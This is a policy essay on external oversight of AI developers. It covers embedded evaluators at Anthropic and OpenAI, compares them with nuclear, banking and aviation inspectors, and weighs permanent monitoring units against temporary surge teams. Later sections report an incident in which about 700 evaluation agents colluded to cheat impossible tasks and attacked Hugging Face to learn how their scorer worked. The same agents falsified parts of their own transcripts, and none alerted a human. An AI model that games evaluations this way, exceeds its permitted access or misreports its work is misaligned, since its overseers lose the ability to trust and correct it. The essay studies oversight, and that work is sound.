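Until recently, outside testers often received only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, partly because a model can do damage during internal use and may behave better when it recognises a test. The danger also depends on how the company oversees the model, including whether its monitors cover every deployment and what staff do when they see something worrying. Apollo concludes that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

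This is clearly right about the research prototype, which OpenAI never meant to release, so outsiders would never have received a final checkpoint. It is less clear for the commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because a good tester might have shown that it would break out of a sandbox if it could. But the attack also required a hole in OpenAI's network and an on-call team that let the hacking evaluation continue, and a tester who receives only the model would not learn about either.

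An evaluator inside OpenAI might have heard about the earlier warnings, but that would not have been enough, since OpenAI's own staff misjudged them. The evaluator's main advantage would have been that nobody was waiting for them to finish the hacking tests.

### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team this kind of access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that the team has six people, with company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant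 to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Outsiders can examine the evidence on the public's behalf and report their conclusions.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly disagree with a redaction without revealing the redacted text. NDTV reports that METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch article, instead says Anthropic may remove all three from METR's publications, which is a weaker restriction. The difference matters most for architecture, because if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, monitoring its written reasoning would become less useful, and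 METR would need to know.

METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute publicly. Readers who see "independently evaluated" on an Anthropic document therefore need to know the evaluator's tier.

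### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four groups. Apollo Research will send six people for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will study subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment or controls, or those of its successors. They will examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

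METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, including cases that the company's own monitors missed. Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses late in training to find deception and similar faults. The fourth group, Goodfire, analyses the inner workings of models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI calls its own researchers the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work. This makes the arrangement closer to consulting than to oversight, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

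| Evaluator | Team and time | What it can examine | What the developer controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; "ongoing", in Amodei's pledge | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk teams can | Narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Which employees Apollo may interview; how much evidence it may publish |
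| METR at OpenAI | The first phase covers one training run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Access and resources, which the two must agree |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests | Who is on the team; any further access; redactions; publication of results on internal models |

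*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* concedes that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce may ask for more access, and it will report publicly what it requested and what OpenAI refused. The most restrictive term bars it from publishing results about internal-only models. Outsiders can already test released models, so the public will learn least about the models that require inside access to test. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can at least compare them with what managers have told it.

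OpenAI also restricts how Apollo talks to staff. Apollo may interview employees whom OpenAI has approved, and can suggest others. According to Boise State Public Radio, if an employee who isn't on the list approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. The team that saw agents on the internet in May might never have appeared on an approved list, because nobody yet knew that the team had seen anything important.

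Apollo can publish what it learns from such conversations only if it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. That gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate, since repeated refusals would look bad.

Employees may be cautious even when they are allowed to talk. In 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, over an alleged leak. He said the leak was a safety-planning document that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive material. He also said he had earlier annoyed managers by sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. An employee who remembers the case could reasonably want written permission before telling an evaluator anything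 that might embarrass the company.

OpenAI told the radio station that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an earlier exercise in July and August, to which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the devices they used never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The evaluators had no independent right to disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI has since loosened its terms a little by giving Apollo and Transluce the right to explain how redactions affected their conclusions.

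Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but thought they clearly broke Altman's promise of employee-level access. METR, for example, had written in October that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions. But OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote, cited in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed.

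### What access has revealed so far

The best evidence of what an insider can find comes from a METR study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The study began before the embedded programme and is separate from it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews.

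METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic had earlier reported 1.7 times in one model's documentation. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Without access to those models, an outsider could not have made this correction.

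METR also rejected some inside evidence. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and because speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company as much. An outsider who had only the polls might have published an alarming and badly wrong number.

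Anthropic's August risk report assessed the danger from models that do AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low. But it was less reassuring than Anthropic about the company's early-warning threshold, which it thought the models had plausibly already crossed. An evaluator afraid of losing its access could easily have justified leaving that out, since the risk was low either way.

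The public can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to verify. He defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them would also show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying.

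That is a fair reason to keep the evidence from the public, but a poor reason to let only METR see it. A government body with cleared staff, such as UK AISI, could read the full version and check whether the evidence supports the conclusions. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so a second reader would know what to ask for.

### Six people and 481 million transcripts

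Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks six people can't audit a frontier developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that employee-level access brings an employee-level volume of documents, and that a team of six will spend most of its time keeping up. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but Krell points out that those banks get whole teams.

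METR's six researchers would need more than 600 years to read the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched, if they divided them up and each read one a minute for eight hours every working day. Evaluators therefore have to delegate the reading, usually to AI. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site in total and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones.

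A small team can still do some jobs well, such as checking a developer's claim that a human approves every task of a certain kind before a model starts it. If 1% of those tasks had no approval, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, and six people could check the sample in a few days. Random sampling is much less likely to catch rare events. Anthropic's search found four serious breaches, and a random sample of 10,000 transcripts would have had about one chance in 12,000 of including any of them.

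Embedded evaluators should probably spend most of their time testing whether the developer's controls work as described, and leave the search for rare incidents to software they have tested themselves. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a similar approach, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. The weakness is that the developer usually writes the claims, so evaluators need the right to add some. Otherwise, their verdict will cover only the questions the developer was least worried about.

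### Consent and money

Each of these arrangements depends on the developer's permission. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A developer can also limit a monitor's work without expelling the monitor, by granting requests slowly or releasing a model before the evaluator has finished. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with a model's safeguards, but UK AISI was unable to test the final version properly, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked.

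Lawsuits may make companies more careful about what evaluators see. In the week of OpenAI's announcement, California sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Anything an embedded evaluator writes down could become evidence in such a case, so OpenAI's lawyers have a reason to keep the list of approved employees short.

Commercial ties can also weaken embedded monitors. Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group under a December 2025 partnership. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no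 other significant commercial business with the developers they assess, a condition Accenture clearly does not meet.

An auditor that sells other services to a client can lose that income if it upsets the client. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and about $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. The other fees don't prove that Andersen's auditors gave in, but in 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Anthropic's own independence criteria rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company. Its evaluators outside the top tier also have less access and weaker rights to publish, which limits what Accenture can see and how much its work should reassure anyone.

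The nonprofits are in a better position. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study of research speed, though it used free access to the company's models. But METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants METR would probably have to recuse itself. However, few people know how to evaluate a frontier model, and many of them know one another, so a strict rule on friendships might exclude everyone competent to do the work.

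Evaluators may also hope to work for the companies they assess, or to sell to them. OpenAI's protocols address the prospect of employment by including disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. Mowshowitz cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to stay separate, but a client's attempt to buy its auditor still raises doubts about the auditor's independence.

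### Inspectors at nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have much longer experience with this kind of access. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and extended the practice after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Each operating site now normally has at least two, and specialists from the NRC's regional offices also visit. Federal rules require the plant to give its stationed inspectors an office and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to, and the plant may not punish an employee for talking to the NRC.

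The NRC limits resident inspectors to seven years at one plant so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. It loses some knowledge of the plant each time one leaves. The industry pays most of the NRC's budget through compulsory fees, but a plant owner can't choose its inspector or stop paying after a bad report.

Despite all this, inspectors missed one of the worst safety failures at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, in Ohio, found that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole through about six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid. Only a steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held in the high-pressure cooling water. The corrosion had probably been going on for years.

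Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, reported in 2004 that NRC inspectors had known of signs of leakage and corrosion but hadn't recognised their importance or fully reported them. Filters in the reactor building, for example, had been clogging with rust and boric acid far more often than usual. The NRC also considered the owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer, so it asked fewer questions and did fewer inspections. FirstEnergy had also given the NRC misleading information, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to settle a criminal case over it.

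Oversight of Davis-Besse had weak points beyond the resident inspectors. In autumn 2001, after other plants had found cracks in similar equipment, NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of the year, but the NRC let it run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general concluded that the NRC had done so largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC's chairman rejected that conclusion. If the inspector general was right, the seven-year limit on resident inspectors' postings did not help, because the people who hesitated worked at headquarters.

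The NRC did use its powers once it knew there was a problem, and kept Davis-Besse closed for two years. It had acted faster in 1987, when it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down about a week after a tip that control-room operators were sleeping on duty. The resident inspectors had not caught the sleeping operators, which is a good argument for letting any employee approach an inspector without going through managers.

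### The SEC and the investment banks

Finance offers a closer parallel to the AI companies' present arrangements. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, started a voluntary programme to supervise five large investment banks: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. The SEC had authority over the banks' brokerage businesses but not over their parent companies. Each parent agreed to supervision, and in return its brokerage could use its own risk models to calculate how much capital it needed.

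In October 2008 Stephen Labaton reported in the *New York Times* that the SEC had assigned seven people to examine the parent companies, which controlled more than $4 trillion in assets. Bear Stearns had collapsed that March. In September the SEC's inspector general found that staff had noticed numerous warning signs at the bank, including its concentration in mortgage securities, heavy borrowing and poor management of mortgage risks. The staff had done nothing to limit the risks, and he concluded that the programme had failed in its mission there. The next day the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme, calling it fundamentally flawed from the start because the banks could opt in or out.

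After Bear Stearns collapsed, the SEC and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York placed staff inside Lehman Brothers. Anton Valukas, whom the bankruptcy court appointed to investigate Lehman's failure, reported in 2010 what they learned. The New York Fed designed two tests of whether Lehman could survive if its lenders suddenly pulled out. Lehman failed both, failed another round under different assumptions, and then passed a test it ran itself. Valukas found no sign that either agency had required the bank to act on the results. On 10 September 2008 Lehman reported $41 billion of liquid assets, but by 12 September it could readily turn less than $2 billion of them into cash. It filed for bankruptcy on 15 September.

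These monitors saw a great deal. But the New York Fed said it had no supervisory authority over Lehman, since it was there only as a possible lender. The SEC did have some authority, but it had deferred to the Fed on the tests and didn't use the Fed's numbers. It isn't clear, though, what an order to Lehman in June would have achieved, because a forced sale of assets could have frightened its lenders sooner.

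### Capture

Capture, in which a monitor gradually adopts the interests or outlook of the organization it monitors, need not involve money. In 2009 the New York Fed's president asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine how it supervised banks. Beim found that examiners deferred too much to the banks and avoided confronting them. One employee told his team that capture had set in within their first three weeks on the job. If capture can happen that fast, moving inspectors every seven years won't prevent it, though the moves should stop it from getting steadily worse.

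Even large on-site teams can fail to act on warnings. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades by one office in London. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main federal regulator, had about 65 examiners on site. A Senate investigation found that the London office had breached its own risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of the year. The bank disclosed many of the breaches in its routine reports to the regulator, but nobody at the regulator followed up.

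Disagreement inside the monitoring body gives some protection if the body tolerates it. The New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner at Goldman Sachs, in 2012 after seven months. She said she was dismissed for refusing to soften a finding that the bank had no proper policy on conflicts of interest, while the Fed cited her performance. A court dismissed her lawsuit without settling who was right. Either way, examiners who heard about the case would have learned that a dissenting finding could be risky.

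Embedded AI evaluators face similar pressures. They will share offices with people who are friendly, expert and often worried about the same dangers, and their future access depends on staying on good terms with the company. A monitoring unit could keep some of its team outside the company's offices to challenge the embedded evaluators' conclusions. It could also ask the evaluators to write down, before they start, what they would consider a serious failure. If they later excuse something on that list, their colleagues can ask what changed.

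### Which conditions made inspectors useful

| Monitors | Power to compel | Who pays | Freedom to publish | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC resident inspectors | The NRC can shut a plant | Government, largely from compulsory industry fees | Most inspection reports are public | At least two per site, plus specialists |
| SEC programme, 2004–2008 | Only while a bank stayed in it | Government | Very limited | Seven for five banks |
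| New York Fed at Lehman, 2008 | None | The Fed | Very limited | A small team |
| METR at Anthropic | None | Not Anthropic, in METR's study of research speed | Yes, with narrow redactions | Six |
| Assessors at OpenAI | None | Not OpenAI, in Transluce's case | Partial | Six from Apollo, plus three other groups |

Of the factors that make monitors effective, legal power has the best evidence behind it. The NRC could close the Peach Bottom nuclear plant within about a week of a tip, while the monitors at Lehman, who lacked that kind of power, recorded one failed test after another. But legal power helps only once monitors have recognised a problem and are willing to press it. It didn't help the inspectors at Davis-Besse recognise corrosion, and the examiners at JPMorgan didn't use the ample power they had.

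All the nuclear and banking monitors had independent pay, so it does not explain why some were more useful than others. Arthur Andersen's case shows that it can still matter. The nuclear fees suggest that industry money is tolerable if the company can neither choose the inspector nor withhold payment. AI developers could likewise pay into a common fund, with someone else deciding which evaluators to hire.

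The case for more staff is strong when seven people cover five banks, but much weaker when 65 cover one. At Davis-Besse, a third inspector with the same training might have overlooked the same clogged filters. An inspector who knew that boric acid corrodes steel would have helped more.

Freedom to publish is harder to judge. Nobody outside learned of Lehman's failed tests in time to object, but publishing them might have started the run they simulated. Secrecy about what speeds up AI research has a similar justification. But publication is almost the only way evaluators without legal power can put pressure on a company. When METR published its findings in November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would release its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood against its safety policy. He may have planned to do so anyway, but he now had a critical outside estimate to answer.

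These cases are few, and most are famous because they went wrong. When an inspector gets a valve replaced in time, the only record is a line in a report that few people read, so resident inspectors look worse than they are. The cases still support changing who decides on access. The nuclear rule gives inspectors a legal right to roughly the access that Amodei and Altman voluntarily promised evaluators. Congress could enact the same rule for AI developers before it settles the harder question of which agency, if any, may stop a training run.

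## When does a temporary surge team do better than a permanent unit?

A surge team does better than a permanent unit when somebody already knows that something has gone wrong, or knows when it might, and the work needs more people or rarer specialists than a permanent unit could keep busy. The team depends on others to notice an incident, and it will be slow to start unless somebody has made arrangements for it in advance.

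### Seven imagined crises

*Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, November 2025) is the fullest American plan for surge teams. It describes seven crises that the United States could plausibly face within two to five years. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Cambridge ERA and the Institute for Law & AI produced the report jointly.

In one of the two defence crises, a company's model pieces together classified facts about spy satellites from public sources. In the other, a military warning system raises threat levels without waiting for the required human checks. In the two cyber crises, a foreign state plants a hidden trigger in the AI that defends the power grid, and an AI espionage agent built by American intelligence breaks out of its test environment and spreads across the internet. In the remaining three, hackers publish the stolen weights of a model good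 at biological design, someone tricks a commercial model into helping make a new pathogen, and a drug company's AI agent designs a toxic chemical and looks for people online to tip it into a reservoir.

The scenario closest to the Hugging Face attack is the one with the escaped espionage agent, although that agent belongs to an intelligence agency. O'Brien and colleagues want a flexible pool of experts partly because they expected some real crises to fall outside their list of scenarios. They sort the experts into eight groups, such as those who probe models for weaknesses and those who trace contaminated data. The stolen weights scenario would need two of these groups, and the power grid scenario would need six.

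A permanent unit with enough people in all eight groups would be expensive and often idle. O'Brien and colleagues think the government could not afford to keep hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries, and that federal pay ceilings would probably rule out such salaries anyway. They also argue that the people with the most current knowledge are those working on the newest models, mostly outside government. When they wrote, CAISI had slightly over 20 staff. The Department of Homeland Security had hired about 50 AI specialists in 2024, but a number of them had already left.

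Bringing outsiders in quickly is hard too. Even fast-track federal hiring routinely takes three to six months, by the main estimate, though most of the evidence for that figure concerns one route, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets universities and nonprofits lend staff to the government but not companies. Another route, for a "critical hiring need", might take only days or a couple of weeks in a crisis, but these appointments can last no more than 60 days a year. Security clearances look like a bigger obstacle. A Secret clearance takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. Foreign citizens, who make up a large part of the field, can't get either clearance.

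### What has to be ready

| Needed for a surge | If nobody has prepared | What to arrange in advance |
|---|---|---|
| People | No complete list of cleared AI specialists exists, even inside government | A list by skill, with employers and conflicts of interest |
| Security clearances | Several months to more than a year | Clear people before they are needed |
| Contracts | Several months or more for a new framework contract, then weeks to two months for each order | Framework contracts with a short activation time |
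| Access to the developer | Lawyers negotiate during the incident | An agreement on systems, staff, records and publication |
| Records | Repairs or routine deletion may destroy them | A duty to copy logs, checkpoints and transcripts before repairs begin |
| A leader | Agencies compete for the same few experts | One named person who can start the team and dissolve it |

O'Brien and colleagues propose "zero-hour" arrangements to save time on the first three rows. The government hires or contracts an expert, completes the clearance, and leaves the expert in their normal job until it needs them. A national AI reserve corps would do the same on a larger scale. Its members would come from companies, universities and nonprofits, train together regularly, and have pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. Most would serve as "special government employees", a status that allows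 up to 130 days of work a year and lets them keep their outside salaries.

The proposed clearance reforms are more modest. Agencies would hire more investigators, use interim clearances more often and accept one another's decisions. They would also agree on how to treat past drug use, since some agencies tolerate almost none and others overlook anything several years old.

These measures would work better for defending a power grid than for investigating a frontier developer. If the incident happened at OpenAI, many of the best-qualified outsiders would work for Anthropic or Google. Federal criminal law bars government employees, including special government employees, from taking part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or their outside employer's. Contractors face looser rules about their personal holdings, but OpenAI would have just as much reason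 to keep a rival's engineer away from its training logs. O'Brien and colleagues suggest information barriers and case-by-case waivers. A simpler option is to recruit from nonprofits, universities and government-funded research centres such as MITRE and RAND, which have more cleared staff, but that excludes the largest pool of experts.

Employers may also refuse to release people. A university or nonprofit that lends staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act can end the loan at any time, and it would most want its own experts back during a large AI incident. A reserve therefore needs to enroll more people than it has positions to fill.

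A surge team also can't fully replace permanent staff. Contractors on a surge team aren't allowed to make decisions on the government's behalf, and the agency that hires them must have employees who can judge their work and propose alternatives.

Somebody must also decide when to call the team. Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on criteria for detecting a loss of control, and developers to write and rehearse escalation procedures. Rehearsals are an easy way to find gaps in those procedures, such as having no deputy who can start the team when the person with that authority is away.

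### Six days at OpenAI

The clearest example of a surge team in 2026 was private. On 29 July, nine days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, it reached an agreement with three outside investigators: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They describe the work in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The two sides agreed on seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. Six of the seven closely resembled questions METR had already published for such an investigation.

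OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. The team started with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and about 150,000 entries from a message board the agents had set up inside a shared software service. The team asked for more and got it, but the full set of 1.2 million entries arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, they warned that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

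On a second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the team checked whether its 285 or so transcripts were complete. It drew 100 messages at random from the board, found 15 that concerned the attack, and could trace only three of those to an agent in its set. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, selected with a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the team could trace 93 to the exact action that produced them.

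Other investigators should copy this check. OpenAI had picked the earlier transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and without the check the team might have mistaken a third of the evidence for nearly all of it. The team learned only on its third visit that agents had falsified small parts of their own records, in about 7% of the transcripts. It also discovered that "PHASEONE", which it had taken for a stage in a plan, was an agent's name. If the team had left after two days, as OpenAI first planned, it would have missed both.

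The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the research prototype and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the test, each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a hidden string as proof. This was impossible for an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, found one another, and within hours had worked out how to produce the strings without breaking in. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they tried to learn how it worked. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scorer and less for the answers. OpenAI hadn't set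 up any such check on the transcripts, so the agents could have submitted their strings and passed.

The agents were quite well organised. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the others. Many recognised that the attack went beyond their task but joined in, reasoning that the results would be useful or that their peers were already doing it. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

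An investigator with only Hugging Face's logs would have seen a large, persistent intrusion and might reasonably have guessed that the intruders wanted the answers. Finding the motive required access to the agents' reasoning and the message board, and people who could interpret both. Three visitors did this in 18 person-days on site, plus writing time.

### What the visitors couldn't check

The agreement covered 26 June to 13 July, though almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes and how training had produced the behaviour. A company would need to understand most of these to know whether the same thing could happen again.

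Some evidence no longer existed. On 6 July OpenAI had replaced the software service that the agents were abusing, which OpenAI says erased every message on their earlier board. METR saw one transcript from before that date. OpenAI had also deactivated and encrypted the research prototype, so the team couldn't test how it would behave with a different task. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR has counted 44 incidents in which developers' agents defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

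The team's reliance on AI to analyse the records caused another problem, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages for them, had also taken part in the attack. METR didn't catch the model lying but couldn't rule out that it had, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it described an agent's disguised attempt to insert harmful code into a Hugging Face project without making clear that the action was malicious. The October federal guidance recommends checking with models from another family, which would have helped here if OpenAI had allowed it.

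OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the scope and terms of the work. METR says that it disclosed every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. It also admits that not wanting to discourage other developers from inviting investigators affected some of its judgement calls about the text. A surge team still wants to be invited back, even though it does not share an office with the developer for years, as METR's embedded team at Anthropic may.

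### Three earlier teams

The United States used a surge team for the Year 2000 problem. Many older computers stored the year as two digits, and engineers feared these machines would fail when 1999 became 2000. In June 1999 President Clinton created an Information Coordination Center in Washington to collect reports from federal agencies, states, industries and foreign governments. The center cost about $50 million. A small core staff set it up, and officials on loan from other agencies joined them over the New Year. It closed later in 2000.

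Very little went wrong. In the most serious American failure that became public, the Pentagon was unable for several hours to process images from some of its spy satellites. The quiet night is little evidence of how well the center would have handled a disaster, and the engineers who had spent years repairing the computers deserve most of the credit. But a temporary team suited the problem because everyone knew the date years in advance, so the staff could rehearse and no one had to detect a problem before the team was assembled.

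The White House was less certain about Russia's plans for Ukraine. In the autumn of 2021, American intelligence agencies saw Russian forces gathering near the border. In November Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, asked Alex Bick, a planner on the National Security Council staff, to lead a "Tiger Team". Ellen Nakashima and Ashley Parker reported in the *Washington Post* in February 2022 that Bick had brought in officials from the departments of Defense, State, Energy, Treasury and Homeland Security. The team wrote a playbook for scenarios ranging from a limited attack to a full invasion, and tested it in two long exercises, one with cabinet members.

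Russia invaded on 24 February, about three months after the team began. Washington and its allies announced heavy sanctions within days, which is fast for measures that so many governments had to accept. The planning probably helped, though diplomats had also spent the winter negotiating with those governments. It didn't correct the mistaken but widespread expectation among American officials that Kyiv would fall quickly. The team had those three months because permanent intelligence agencies had followed the Russian army for decades and could tell that this build-up was unusual.

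The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) audit of Boeing allows a more direct comparison, because the FAA already had a permanent office overseeing the company. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have secured the plug.

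The FAA sent about two dozen inspectors to Boeing's factory in Renton and about half a dozen to Spirit AeroSystems, which had built the fuselage. The inspections took six weeks. That March, Mark Walker reported in the *New York Times* that Boeing had failed 33 of 89 product audits, with 97 alleged breaches of its obligations. At Spirit, inspectors saw mechanics use a hotel key card to check a door seal.

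The permanent office had not prevented any of this. Michael Whitaker, who then ran the FAA, told senators in June 2024 that the agency had been too hands-off, focusing too much on paperwork audits and too little on inspection. In its 2025 final report, the NTSB listed the FAA's ineffective surveillance of Boeing as a contributing factor in the accident. The FAA had failed to make Boeing correct repeated problems with how workers recorded the removal of parts.

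This doesn't prove that temporary inspectors are better, because inspectors who arrive after an accident look harder, and the permanent staff may have known about some of the 97 breaches. But the temporary inspectors did use a different method. They spent their time watching people work. A permanent office can do that too, and the FAA later put more of its own inspectors on the factory floor. The FAA also needed permanent staff to follow up. After the accident, it limited Boeing's production of these aircraft to 38 a month, and it didn't raise the limit until October 2025, a year and a half after the audit ended.

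### The cost of each design

A permanent unit of twenty people takes 7,300 person-days a year, counting every calendar day. A surge team of sixty people who serve for thirty days takes 1,800 per activation. If everyone costs the same per day, the two designs cost the same at about four activations a year (7,300 ÷ 1,800 = 4.1), and the surge team is cheaper if there are fewer activations.

Training and higher pay reduce that number. Suppose each reservist trains for ten days a year and only a third can come when called. A team of 60 then needs a reserve of 180.

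| Assumptions | Yearly cost before any activation, in permanent person-days | Activations a year at which the designs cost the same |
|---|---|---|
| No training or retainers | 0 | 4.1 |
| 60 reservists, ten days' training each | 600 | 3.7 |
| 180 reservists, ten days' training each | 1,800 | 3.1 |
| 180 reservists who cost twice as much per day as permanent staff | 3,600 | 1.0 |

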